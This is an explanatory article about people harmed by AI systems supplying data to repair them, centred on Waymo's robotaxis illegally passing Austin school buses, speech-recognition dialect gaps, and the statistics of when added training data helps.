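# When people harmed by an AI system help supply the data to fix it

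## What does it mean for harmed people to supply the data?

In early December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, lent seven buses and a parking lot for four hours to Waymo, whose self-driving cars had been illegally passing the district's stopped buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. This is one example of a wider practice in which a developer whose AI system has harmed or failed a group of people asks that group for data to fix it. Speakers of a dialect that voice assistants transcribe incorrectly may record their speech. People who receive abuse online may label abusive posts, or try to get a chatbot to repeat a stereotype.

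The developer is the company or public body that builds or runs the system and can change it. Affected people are those the system has harmed or served badly, and others exposed to the same fault. A contributor supplies data, labels or tests, and is either an affected person or an organization acting for affected people.

### How thin data become a fault

Training data are the examples from which a model learns, such as recordings paired with correct transcripts. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink its average error over those examples. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write the aim as finding a function f that minimises

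$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{P}}\,[J(f(x),y)]$$

Here x is an input (a recording), y is the right answer (its transcript), J is the penalty for a wrong answer, and P̂ is the mix of examples in the training data.

Training minimises the average error across all recordings. If 95% of them come from group A and 5% from group B, cutting A's error by one point lowers the average as much as cutting B's by nineteen. Where the model cannot serve both groups equally well, training favours A. The model also has fewer examples from B to learn from, and Suresh and Guttag point out that this can happen even in a perfectly drawn sample. A group that makes up 5% of the population will supply 5% of the examples, which may still be too few. Coverage, meaning how well the data represent the people and situations the system will encounter, therefore depends partly on the absolute number of examples.

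Testing can hide the problem. Developers measure how well a model works on examples kept out of training. If these evaluation data have the same 95-to-5 mix, a model that gets 2% of A's items wrong and 30% of B's will have an overall error rate of 3.4%, which looks fine.

ImageNet, a widely used image collection, drew about 45% of its pictures from the United States and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite work showing that a classifier trained on it was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of audio and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19%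 for white speakers. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), a paper on speech models, reports that the team traced the gap to how the systems handled sound, because it remained when the speakers said identical phrases. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, describes systems that treat correct dialect grammar as a mistake because their training data follow standard grammar. The survey also finds children and older people badly under-represented.

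If nothing is done, the gap can widen. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) describes a cycle in which a system works poorly for a group, its members use it less, and the developer collects even less of their speech. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented American dialects, and 107 listed giving up the technology as one of the ways they cope when it fails.

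### From complaint to repair

A repair has six steps, though developers may merge or skip some of them.

1. **Report.** Someone notices the fault and makes it known. Affected people can do this themselves, but outsiders often do it for them. The speech gap came to light through university researchers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclosed about them, classes it as a risk that the providers disclosed neither before nor after.

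2. **Diagnosis.** The developer works out the cause. More examples will help if coverage was thin, and may do nothing if, say, the labels carry the prejudice. Affected people can narrow the search by saying exactly what goes wrong. One of Liang and Wassink's respondents on the Gulf Coast listed slang such as "chile", song titles that contain slang, and Black friends' names that Siri could not match to a contact.

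3. **Data collection.** Contributors record, photograph, label or write examples. They can also help decide which examples to collect, if the developer lets them.

4. **Retraining or another change.** The developer may train a new model from scratch. It may instead use fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some faults call for a different remedy altogether, such as a new filter or a changed threshold. Affected people have the least access here, because the developer holds the model. They can still argue over which remedy to try.

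5. **Testing.** The developer measures the changed system on evaluation data. Contributors can supply these too, but the developer has to keep them out of training, since a good score on examples the model has already seen proves little. Contributors can also press for separate results for their own group and for a say in what counts as a pass.

6. **Release.** The new version reaches the public, whose members may differ from the people in the test data. Affected people are well placed to see whether the fault persists, and if it does, the sequence starts again with a new report. Regulators may check as well: in November 2026 the US road-safety agency began reviewing whether Waymo's software update had cured the school bus fault, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

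In practice, affected people take part in the early responses to AI incidents but are missing from the record of later ones. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, sorted the responses to 1,060 AI incidents by type and by who began them. Affected users took part in 28 of the 95 cases of public outcry and started 84 of the 176 legal actions. Developers changed the system's design in 112 cases. Companies initiated 109 of those changes, and affected users initiated none.

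That zero is uncertain because the incidents come mostly from news coverage, which misses unpublicized fixes, and the language model that coded them agreed with human coders 79% of the time about who had acted. More importantly, the count covers only who *initiated* a change, so it would leave out a group that supplied the data for a repair begun by a company.

### What contributors hand over

Raw recordings are sound, images or sensor readings with no judgement attached. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded 300 hours of their language, te reo Māori, which they also annotated. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) consider this enough data to build speech recognition. The speakers were working for their own community rather than for a company that had failed them, but a developer repairing a speech system would need the same kind of material.

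Annotation means attaching judgements to examples, such as marking a post as abusive. Tattle, a civic technology organisation in India, keeps a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. Its contributors add terms and record how severe each one is and what makes it offensive. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes how these contributors changed the labels as well as applying them. They pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work as an occupation, and suggested adding "profession" as a category.

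Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to record the failure and fix it. A second Tattle project was similar. In six online workshops, 23 contributors wrote Hindi prompts to test how safely chatbots handle hate and sex-related crimes. They were building a fixed set of evaluation data for MLCommons, an engineering consortium, rather than attacking one company's model live, but both tasks require much the same knowledge of what an abuser would type.

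Evidence of failures documents what a system has already done wrong. For example, Austin's bus cameras recorded 20 videos of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Affected people can often gather such evidence without the developer's permission, and they can give it to a regulator, a court or a newspaper as easily as to the developer.

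### Who contributes

Sometimes the contributor is the person the system harmed. A respondent in Atlanta told Liang and Wassink that speech recognition failures left them feeling "embarrassed, sad, and defeated". The respondent was willing to give recordings and thought they should be paid for them.

To fill a gap in the data, though, the developer rarely needs that particular person. Other speakers of the dialect can supply the missing sounds, including some who have never used a voice assistant. They face the same fault, but they may have no complaint of their own and no history with the company. The distinction between people who were harmed and other contributors can be unclear. Some of Tattle's contributors had experienced the abuse themselves, while others knew it from working closely with victims.

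An institution can also act for affected people, as a school district does for its pupils. It may own things that no family has, such as a bus fleet with cameras. For one expansion of its slur list, Tattle paid four feminist media organisations, which supplied the contributors. The arrangement is practical, but an institution's agreement doesn't mean that everyone it acts for agrees. Pupils and parents may want something different from the district's transport office.

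### What sets the practice apart

Ordinary crowdworkers also label data for AI systems. Birhane and colleagues note that more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, checked the images in ImageNet. Anyone who could recognise a picture could do that work. People who contribute to a repair differ from crowdworkers because they have a connection to the fault. Payment does not distinguish the two groups, since Tattle also pays its contributors.

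Birhane and colleagues write, "To participate, requires knowing that one is participating." Scraping, however, takes people's data without asking them. A dialect speaker whose videos end up in a training set may improve a speech system without choosing to.

In a consultation, people give advice but not data. Before Liang and Wassink ran their survey, the Seattle Black Community Advisory Board commented on the wording of its questions and on how well the project matched the board's own goals. The survey respondents then supplied the data. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) sorts participation into work, consultation and justice, and warns that organisations can exploit people's involvement without recognising it as work. Supplying repair data is plainly work under that scheme, but it is much harder to say whether it also amounts to justice.

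### What each side wants from it

The developer wants data it lacks and may struggle to get elsewhere, particularly if the people harmed have stopped using its product. It may also want credit for cooperating. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin, Waymo mentioned its "collaborative data collection" with the Austin district and claimed a "material improvement" in its cars' performance.

Most affected people seem to want the system to work. Of 212 people who answered Liang and Wassink's question about giving voice samples, 75.5% said yes, 17.9% said maybe and 6.6% said no. These figures may overstate willingness, because ticking "yes" on a questionnaire is easier than recording for an hour, and the researchers recruited through flyers, community centres and word of mouth rather than drawing a random sample. Still, 63.3% of those asked said they would pay for a service that understood them better,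 which suggests that many were not indifferent.

Most of the Tattle contributors whom Chandhiramowuli and colleagues interviewed cared more about influencing online safety than about the fee, and most would let social media platforms have the data for free. One called this unfair but saw no alternative, because the platforms are "not gonna do it on their own". Money mattered more to others. One former contributor, an author and policy consultant, turned down the chatbot project because the pay was too low.

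The developer's need for data can also give affected people leverage, because they can refuse to supply it unless the developer makes changes they want. They might instead give the data to a competitor whose values they prefer, a form of protest that *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) describes.

People asked to help have responded in three broad ways. Some contribute because they expect the system to stay in use whatever they do and think their data may make it less harmful. Some contribute on conditions, such as pay or control through a data steward (a body that holds data for a group and decides who may use it and for what). They set conditions partly to avoid co-optation, where a process uses critics' help or good name without giving them influence over the outcome. Others refuse, as the Māori community did when it kept its recordings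 from companies. Some refuse because they share a worry of the scholar Ruha Benjamin. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera, 2020) quotes her as saying that inclusion can make people "more accurately identifiable, in an unjust set of social relations".

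## What happened when Austin's schools lent Waymo their buses?

Austin Independent School District had been fining Waymo before it started helping the company. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus) extended, and stay stopped until the bus moves off. Cameras on every bus in the district film drivers who don't. A contractor called BusPatrol filters the footage, and the district's police decide which clips show an offence. The vehicle's owner, which for a driverless taxi is Waymo, then gets a $300 ticket in the post.

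In the first weeks of the 2025–26 school year, nobody at the district realised how many of these tickets were going to one company. Then, in September, a phone video spread online of a Waymo in Atlanta driving around a stopped bus while children got off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the Atlanta incident led the district to go back through its own video. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing. By late October the cameras had recorded 12 passes. On 29 October a district lawyer wrote to Waymo asking for $2,100 in unpaid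 fines and immediate action, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

### The August software and the November fix

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA in December, gives the fullest explanation of the fault. Waymo's cars have a feature meant to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and by mid-September it had installed that release widely. With the new predictions, a car that had detected a school bus and had stopped or begun to stop would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would clear the way by driving on too early.

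Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The company's own monitoring detected this. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee approved a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. It also changed the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways, which Waymo did not describe.

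On 5 November, the first day of the rollout, Waymo wrote to the district that it had made "certain software updates". In a reply on 20 November, the district's lawyers counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, and pointed out that five had happened after Waymo's assurance (Austin ISD, 2025). In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

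The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The dates support only the complaint about speed. The last of the 19 passes was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished the rollout, so all five cars may still have been running the old software.

In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The district's cameras recorded 19 passes between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. At least seven of those passes therefore had no citation that Waymo attributed to the August software. Waymo may not yet have matched those tickets to its own records, or the cars may have passed the buses for another reason, in which case the November fix would not have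 stopped them from doing it again.

### A refused request and a recall

The district's letter also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company had made deeper changes and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. The district added that it was considering its legal options. Waymo asked the same day for a meeting in person but refused to stop driving during those hours. "They disagreed with our risk assessment and declined that request," Pickford told FOX 7 Austin.

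Waymo had options other than shutting down or carrying on as before. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, lists two in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The company could have put human safety drivers in the cars, or it could have kept the cars away from buses, whose positions are available through online tracking apps. As far as Koopman knew, it did neither.

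The letter had more effect on the federal regulator. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about it. Topka (2025) cited the district's 19 incidents and asked whether Waymo had stopped driving during the hours in question, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. The company announced it that Friday and repeated that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo's chronology for the regulator mentions neither the district's letter nor Topka's email. The company may have been heading for a recall anyway, but it decided on one eight days after Topka asked.

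The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles but involved no new software. In the car industry, a recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect, together with a remedy, and Waymo had already installed the remedy by 17 November. The November update and the December recall were therefore the same fix, though news reports often mention them as if Waymo had tried twice. Koopman also refers to two failed fixes, and if he means these two, he is counting the same software twice.

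### Four hours in a parking lot

After failing to get Waymo's cars off the road, the district offered to help improve them. Kris Hafezizadeh, its executive director of transportation, made the offer in early December, according to School Transportation News, while WIRED puts the session in the middle of the month. WIRED's date fits better with Hafezizadeh's remark that Waymo "had another two or three violations" afterwards, because the district recorded passes on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

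Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. According to WIRED, the district chose the buses to represent its fleet of more than 550. It made sense to include different makes, since the buses in two January passes that federal investigators later singled out were made by Thomas Built and International. Hafezizadeh said the district's staff did whatever Waymo's people asked. The cars recorded the buses' amber warning lights and red stopping lights at varying distances.

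Hafezizadeh described the session as a chance to test the software in Waymo's cars. Waymo instead called it data collection in its January statement to FOX 7 Austin, saying that it covered "various light patterns and conditions" and that the company was "reviewing these learnings". A test would have shown the district whether the cars stopped for these seven buses, but data collection gave Waymo recordings whose value only Waymo could judge.

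Neither Hafezizadeh's account nor Waymo's statement mentions payment, or a written agreement on how Waymo would use the recordings and whether it would report back. Whatever conditions the district may have set, it did not get Waymo to pause driving during school hours, since it was asking for that pause again on 14 January.

### The passes that came after

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November, and seven more passes in Austin are publicly documented after that date. The first was on 1 December, before the parking-lot session. A Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights on for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Three more followed that month and two in January. The last was on 25 March 2026, while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving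 a Waymo vehicle*.

Outsiders understand the 12 January pass best because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, has published a preliminary account of it. That account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a bus picking up pupils on East Oltorf Street just before eight in the morning. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then went past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human driver went past. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind followed it.

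Five of the six vehicles that broke the law at that stop had human drivers. The sixth, a Waymo, had performed better than the others until a worker gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the worker gave that answer.

Two days later a Waymo passed a bus on a route for pupils with special needs. That brought the district's total to 25, where it remained on 10 February, according to Jim Harris's School Transportation News column, *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*. So the cameras recorded 19 passes in the first three months of the school year, six in the two months after the fix (which included the winter holidays), and then apparently only one in the ten weeks to 25 March.

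That drop is the best evidence that the parking-lot session helped. Harris writes that Waymo updated its software a couple of weeks after the session "as a result" of it, which would have been around the turn of the year. Two passes followed in January, one involving the remote worker's mistake, and then came a long gap. But these numbers are very small. Harris gives no source for the link between the session and the update, and in mid-January Waymo still said it was "reviewing" what it had learned. The count could also have fallen because Waymo changed its instructions to remote staff or fixed something unrelated to the recordings.

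NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to review the fix, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported the fix complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. NHTSA will look for the causes of those later incidents.

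This is hard to reconcile with the public record. Austin documented 19 passes before the fix and seven after it, and Atlanta's schools recorded only six in total. Even if all six came after the fix, most of the known passes would still have come before it. NHTSA must have left out many of Austin's early cases or, more likely, counted incidents that nobody has made public. The agency has kept the total confidential, though it refers to "a large number" of reports and lists eight citations from the Austin district, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). In December 2025 it had ordered Waymo to list every such incident the company knew of, so the extra cases may well have come from Waymo.

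NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the November fix shows that the fix didn't end the problem, but the cars didn't necessarily get worse. The faulty software was on the road for about three months, and nearly a year then passed between the fix and the query. Even if the number of incidents per week had halved after the fix, most of them could still have happened in that longer period.

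Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny could not check the claim. In Austin, where every bus has cameras, several months of term without a citation would be good evidence of improvement, even allowing for the summer holidays. It would be weaker evidence in Atlanta, where, as Koopman observes, reports depend on somebody seeing the car.

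### Did the recordings fit the fault?

More recordings of bus lights help a car that fails to recognise them, but the car in the recall report had detected the bus and yielded to it before a badly ranked rule made it drive on. Waymo says it corrected that ranking in November, a month before the session. The rule acted on a wrong prediction that the car was in the bus's way, and better examples might reduce errors like that. But the useful examples would probably show children boarding buses in traffic, which recordings made in a parking lot would not include.

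The recordings are a little more relevant to the January case, because a car that could read the lights with confidence would not have needed to ask anybody. Still, the car asked the right question, and the most direct fix would be to the work of the person who answered it, including what the worker could see, how long they had, and whether a single "No" should be enough to send a car past an extended stop arm. NHTSA (2025) had already raised this in its information request to Waymo on 3 December, less than six weeks before the Michigan worker's answer. In the first of 12 numbered demands, it asked about the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped school bus.

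Other passes do look like failures of recognition. Reporters at the Austin station KXAN, whose story NewsNation carried, watched the district's videos and saw some Waymos that never stopped. Others drove past the first stop arm, braked abruptly alongside the bus, and then passed the second. Hafezizadeh likewise said that some cars did not stop before reaching the bus. Waymo said that its car in the Atlanta incident was leaving a driveway the bus had blocked, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there. If its cars were missing the signals or detecting them late, it was reasonable for Waymo to want recordings of real lights on several makes of bus. Its interest in "light patterns" suggests that its engineers thought recognition was at least part of the problem.

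Koopman suspects something broader. A stop sign on a school bus means something different from a stop sign on a post, and a car encounters it far less often. He writes that trouble with rare situations and unusual rules is "exactly the type of problem" he would expect from end-to-end machine learning, in which a single trained system turns sensor readings into driving. If he is right, more examples of school buses would be a sensible remedy, though four hours' worth might not be enough. He says he doesn't know the root cause. Waymo's own account, in which a change to one part of the software set off an older feature in another, sounds more like a conflict between two components than a shortage of examples. But that account covers 12 citations, all from before the fix was complete.

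Waymo has not said publicly whether it trained on the recordings, tested with them or set them aside. Nobody has published a cause for any of the passes after 17 November except the one on 12 January. NHTSA may already have some of the answers. In December it asked Waymo for every test and analysis related to the school bus problem that the company had conducted or was planning, set a deadline of 20 January, and threatened fines of up to $27,874 a day. The district had no comparable way to make Waymo answer. The NTSB's final report should include more detail, but Koopman expects such reports to take one to two years.

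### Were the cars worse than human drivers?

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios. It also cited a broader record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Nobody has reported an injury from the cars passing school buses in Austin, and Waymo told NHTSA that the sensors which detect and avoid people kept working as they passed.

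Human drivers often pass Austin's school buses illegally. The district issued more than 7,000 tickets between August and mid-January, and 24 of them went to Waymo. Pickford acknowledged to FOX 7 Austin that this looks like "a small drop in the bucket", but he objected to the repeat violations. About 98% of those who got a ticket in the first semester did not get a second one, which suggests that most people learn from a ticket, while Waymo kept getting them.

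This comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, which was driving more than 100 cars around the city all day, while an ordinary motorist who gets one ticket may not meet another stopped school bus for weeks. But Waymo's cars share their software, so a fix for one can be applied to all of them. That is supposed to be an advantage of the technology, and it makes the repeated passes more troubling than the same number by unrelated drivers.

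In his column for School Transportation News, Harris compares illegal passes per vehicle. Greater Austin's 2.1 million vehicles made about 8,000, or one for every 263 vehicles. Waymo's fleet of just over 100 cars made 25, or one for every four. Harris concludes that Waymo's rate was 65 times higher. That almost certainly overstates how much worse Waymo's cars drive, because many of the 2.1 million vehicles seldom go near an Austin school bus, whereas robotaxis drive on city streets whenever they are in service. Koopman estimates "perhaps 10x worse" from what he calls back-of-the-envelope analysis, but doesn't show the calculation.

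A fair comparison would divide illegal passes by the number of times a driver came upon a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every car it operates. Until someone publishes it, along with a similar estimate for human drivers, Waymo's claim to do better and its critics' claims that it does far worse are both guesses. Waymo's pedestrian figure can't settle the question either, because a car can rarely hit people overall and still be dangerous around stopped school buses, where small children cross the road expecting traffic to have stopped. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, according to NHTSA.

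### The footage the district already had

The district had its own stop-arm footage, separate from the recordings it helped Waymo make, and it released video of the 19 passes to the public. Topka got the number she raised with Waymo from the district's letter, which was based on that video. The district's police used the same camera system to issue the tickets that Waymo later had to account for in its recall report. When the NTSB reconstructed the events of 12 January, it had video evidence of the stop and noted that the bus had stop-arm cameras. It also made the district a party to the investigation, alongside Waymo.

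NHTSA opened its first investigation because of the viral phone video from Atlanta, when Austin was only beginning to understand what its cameras had caught, so Harris is not quite right to credit Austin's footage with prompting both federal investigations. The footage added a dated series of offences to that single clip, long enough to show that the problem had continued after Waymo said it had acted. Koopman thinks the case centred on Austin mainly because Austin had the cameras, and he suggests that other school districts consider fitting them before robotaxis arrive.

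## When can more data from affected people repair a system?

More data can fix a fault only if a shortage of examples helped cause it. Waymo's cars recorded Austin's buses in a parking lot, but nobody outside the company knows whether too few examples were part of the cause in that case. Statisticians have a standard way to separate errors that more examples would reduce from errors that they would not. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) uses it to explain why a model can be less accurate for some groups than for others.

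### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which intensive-care patients will die. Its average error for a group of patients, a, is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{error}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a$$

N is noise, the error that remains even in the best possible prediction from the available measurements. If two patients have identical records and only one dies, no model can predict both outcomes correctly from those records.

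B is statistical bias (not prejudice), the error that comes from using a type of model that can't fit the real pattern. A straight line drawn through points on a curve will miss in the same places however many points there are.

V is variance, the error that depends on which examples happened to end up in the training data. If the hospital retrained its model on a different sample of patients, some predictions would flip, and they would tend to flip more often for groups with few patients in the sample. (Where the model is usually wrong about a patient, a flip corrects the mistake, so the formula subtracts it.)

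More examples from a group mainly reduce the part of a model's error on that group that comes from variance. Reducing bias takes a more flexible model, and reducing noise takes better measurements. If a phone's microphone loses the sounds that distinguish two words, more recordings from that phone won't help the system tell them apart. Extra examples can also make the limits of the measurements more obvious. *Data-IQ* (2022) describes an experiment in which the share of ambiguous cases rose as the dataset grew, because more people with matching measurements had different outcomes.

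Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise is higher for one group and nobody collects new measurements, a developer can equalise error rates only by making predictions worse than they need to be. They argue that most techniques for making models fairer do this, which is a bad trade-off in a hospital.

### A worked example

Take a made-up system whose error for a group depends on n, the number of training examples from that group:

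$$\text{error}(n) = \text{floor} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The floor represents noise and bias, and the second term represents variance. Here are the errors for one group with a floor of 0.04 and another with a floor of 0.12.

| Examples from the group | Error, floor of 0.04 | Error, floor of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1,600 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

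Going from 100 to 400 examples cuts each group's error by five percentage points, so early progress looks the same in both groups. But the error of the group with the higher floor never drops below 0.12, while the other group's error is below that level with 157 examples. Each additional example that contributors supply also reduces the error by less, since halving the removable part of the error takes four times as many examples.

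A learning curve is a graph of error against the number of examples. Developers can draw one without collecting new data, by training on larger and larger portions of the data they already have. If they knew that the error followed the square-root rule above, they could find the floor from two points, by doubling the error at 400 examples and subtracting the error at 100. But real curves fall at different rates, and Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is hard to estimate because, at realistic sample sizes, the part that falls with more data tends to make up most of the error. A steep early improvement is therefore weak evidence of where the improvement will stop.

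Their own experiments gave mixed results. One model used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. It missed high earners more often among women than among men, and this gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Extrapolating to unlimited data still left a gap of about four percentage points, and a gap of about eight points in how often the model mistook lower earners for high earners. Another model, which predicted book ratings from reviews, did worse on books by women. Extrapolation suggested that more reviews from the less represented gender could close that gap.

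A group that makes up a small share of the data may still have enough examples. In Chen and colleagues' study of 25,879 intensive-care patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 70.8%.

### How many examples each group needs

The worked example ignores everyone outside the group, although their data can help too. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added a term for them:

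$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here n_g is the number of examples from group g, n is the total from all groups, and δ is the floor. σ and τ reflect how much each kind of example matters, while p and q set how quickly the benefit fades. When the researchers fitted the formula to pictures of animals and vehicles, the error for each group depended almost entirely on its own examples. For book reviews in two genres, the total mattered more. In cases like the book reviews, data from people the system already serves well could help repair it.

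If groups differ only in size, the formula implies that a small group should supply a larger share of the examples than its share of the population, even when the developer cares only about the average error. With fewer examples to begin with, the small group's error falls more with each one added. Under the square-root rule from the worked example, a group that makes up 5% of the population should supply about 12% of the examples.

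A small pilot can help a developer decide how much data to collect from each group. Rolf and colleagues drew 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy, fitted a version of the formula to them, and used it to choose the mix for a larger collection. That mix gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than either equal shares or population shares did, with no loss of overall accuracy. But when they repeated the pilot ten times, the suggested share for one genre in a collection eight times the pilot's size ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A developer should probably collect in stages and refit the formula after each one, instead of asking a community for 40,000 recordings based on one pilot.

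A dataset can also include many examples from a group but too few of a particular kind. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of students' work, describes a dataset in which high-scoring answers made up only 3.76% of the responses from students still learning English, and less than 1% of all responses. A model trained on such data could easily learn to associate English learners' language with low scores. Collecting another thousand answers from English learners in the same way would add only about 38 high-scoring ones.

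### When added data make things worse

Extra examples can make a model worse, although the formulas so far assume they never do. Rolf and colleagues trained a model to detect skin cancer on 16,965 images from several studies. One study had contributed 7,401 images, all of benign lesions. Leaving it out made the model perform better on images from the other studies. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

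*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) looked for the same effect in 12 American hospitals, using models that predicted deaths in intensive care. For one hospital, a model trained on its own patients had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised that to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. More examples reduced the variance, but examples from dissimilar hospitals also shifted the model towards patterns that didn't hold in the hospital where doctors would use it.

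To measure similarity, the researchers trained a second model to tell two hospitals' records apart. The more easily it could tell them apart, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other, though the correlation was only 0.3. Differences in the patients' age, race and sex did not significantly predict the drop in performance. It may therefore not be enough for contributors to match the affected group's demographics if their data come from different equipment or routines.

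Better overall performance can also hide harm to a particular group. When Shen and colleagues added data from the three similar hospitals, the AUC rose, but accuracy for the worst-served group of patients fell from 75% to 50%. At another hospital, the same strategy raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 58% to 83%. They attributed the drop to small samples, and a few patients could account for swings that large. It therefore makes sense to test each group separately after every addition, with enough people in each test to give reliable results.

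Something similar happens in language models. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, tried to improve models' answers to questions that require combining several facts. They fine-tuned the models on several types of exercise generated from neuroscience papers, always with 6,000 examples in total. Training on all seven other types of exercise raised one model's accuracy from 20% to only 22%. When they dropped three types that had been interfering, including critiques of research methods, it reached 34%. The study compared types of exercise, not groups of people, so it doesn't show that one community's data will interfere with another's. It does weaken the assumption that a developer can safely add whatever data it is given.

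### What changes with large models

Before a developer fine-tunes a large model, the model has already learned from millions or billions of examples. How much a group's data will add depends on what the model has learned from them.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size while varying one group's share from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model worked equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the fine-tuning data included none of them. Neither a group's share of the earlier training data nor the model's initial accuracy on that group reliably predicted whether the group would benefit from a larger share of the fine-tuning data.

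The better predictor was how differently the model represented the groups internally. Alloula and colleagues compared cases with the same correct answer, such as older and younger patients with the same diagnosis, and measured how far apart the model placed them on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, and fine-tuning leaves the representation as it was, then two models fine-tuned on different mixes satisfy

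$$|\text{change in group accuracy}| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{change in overall accuracy}|$$

If the distance is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix could move the group's accuracy by at most two percentage points. In two radiology models, each trained on more than a million images, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by imaging procedure or camera view raised average accuracy across those groups by about three points.

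This measurement is attractive because a developer can take it before asking anyone for data, but it needs care. The experiments swapped examples within a fixed total, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when a developer adds data. Coarse categories such as "white" and "non-white" may also hide a smaller group that would benefit. Alloula and colleagues warn that companies could misuse the finding as an excuse not to invest in data for marginalised groups.

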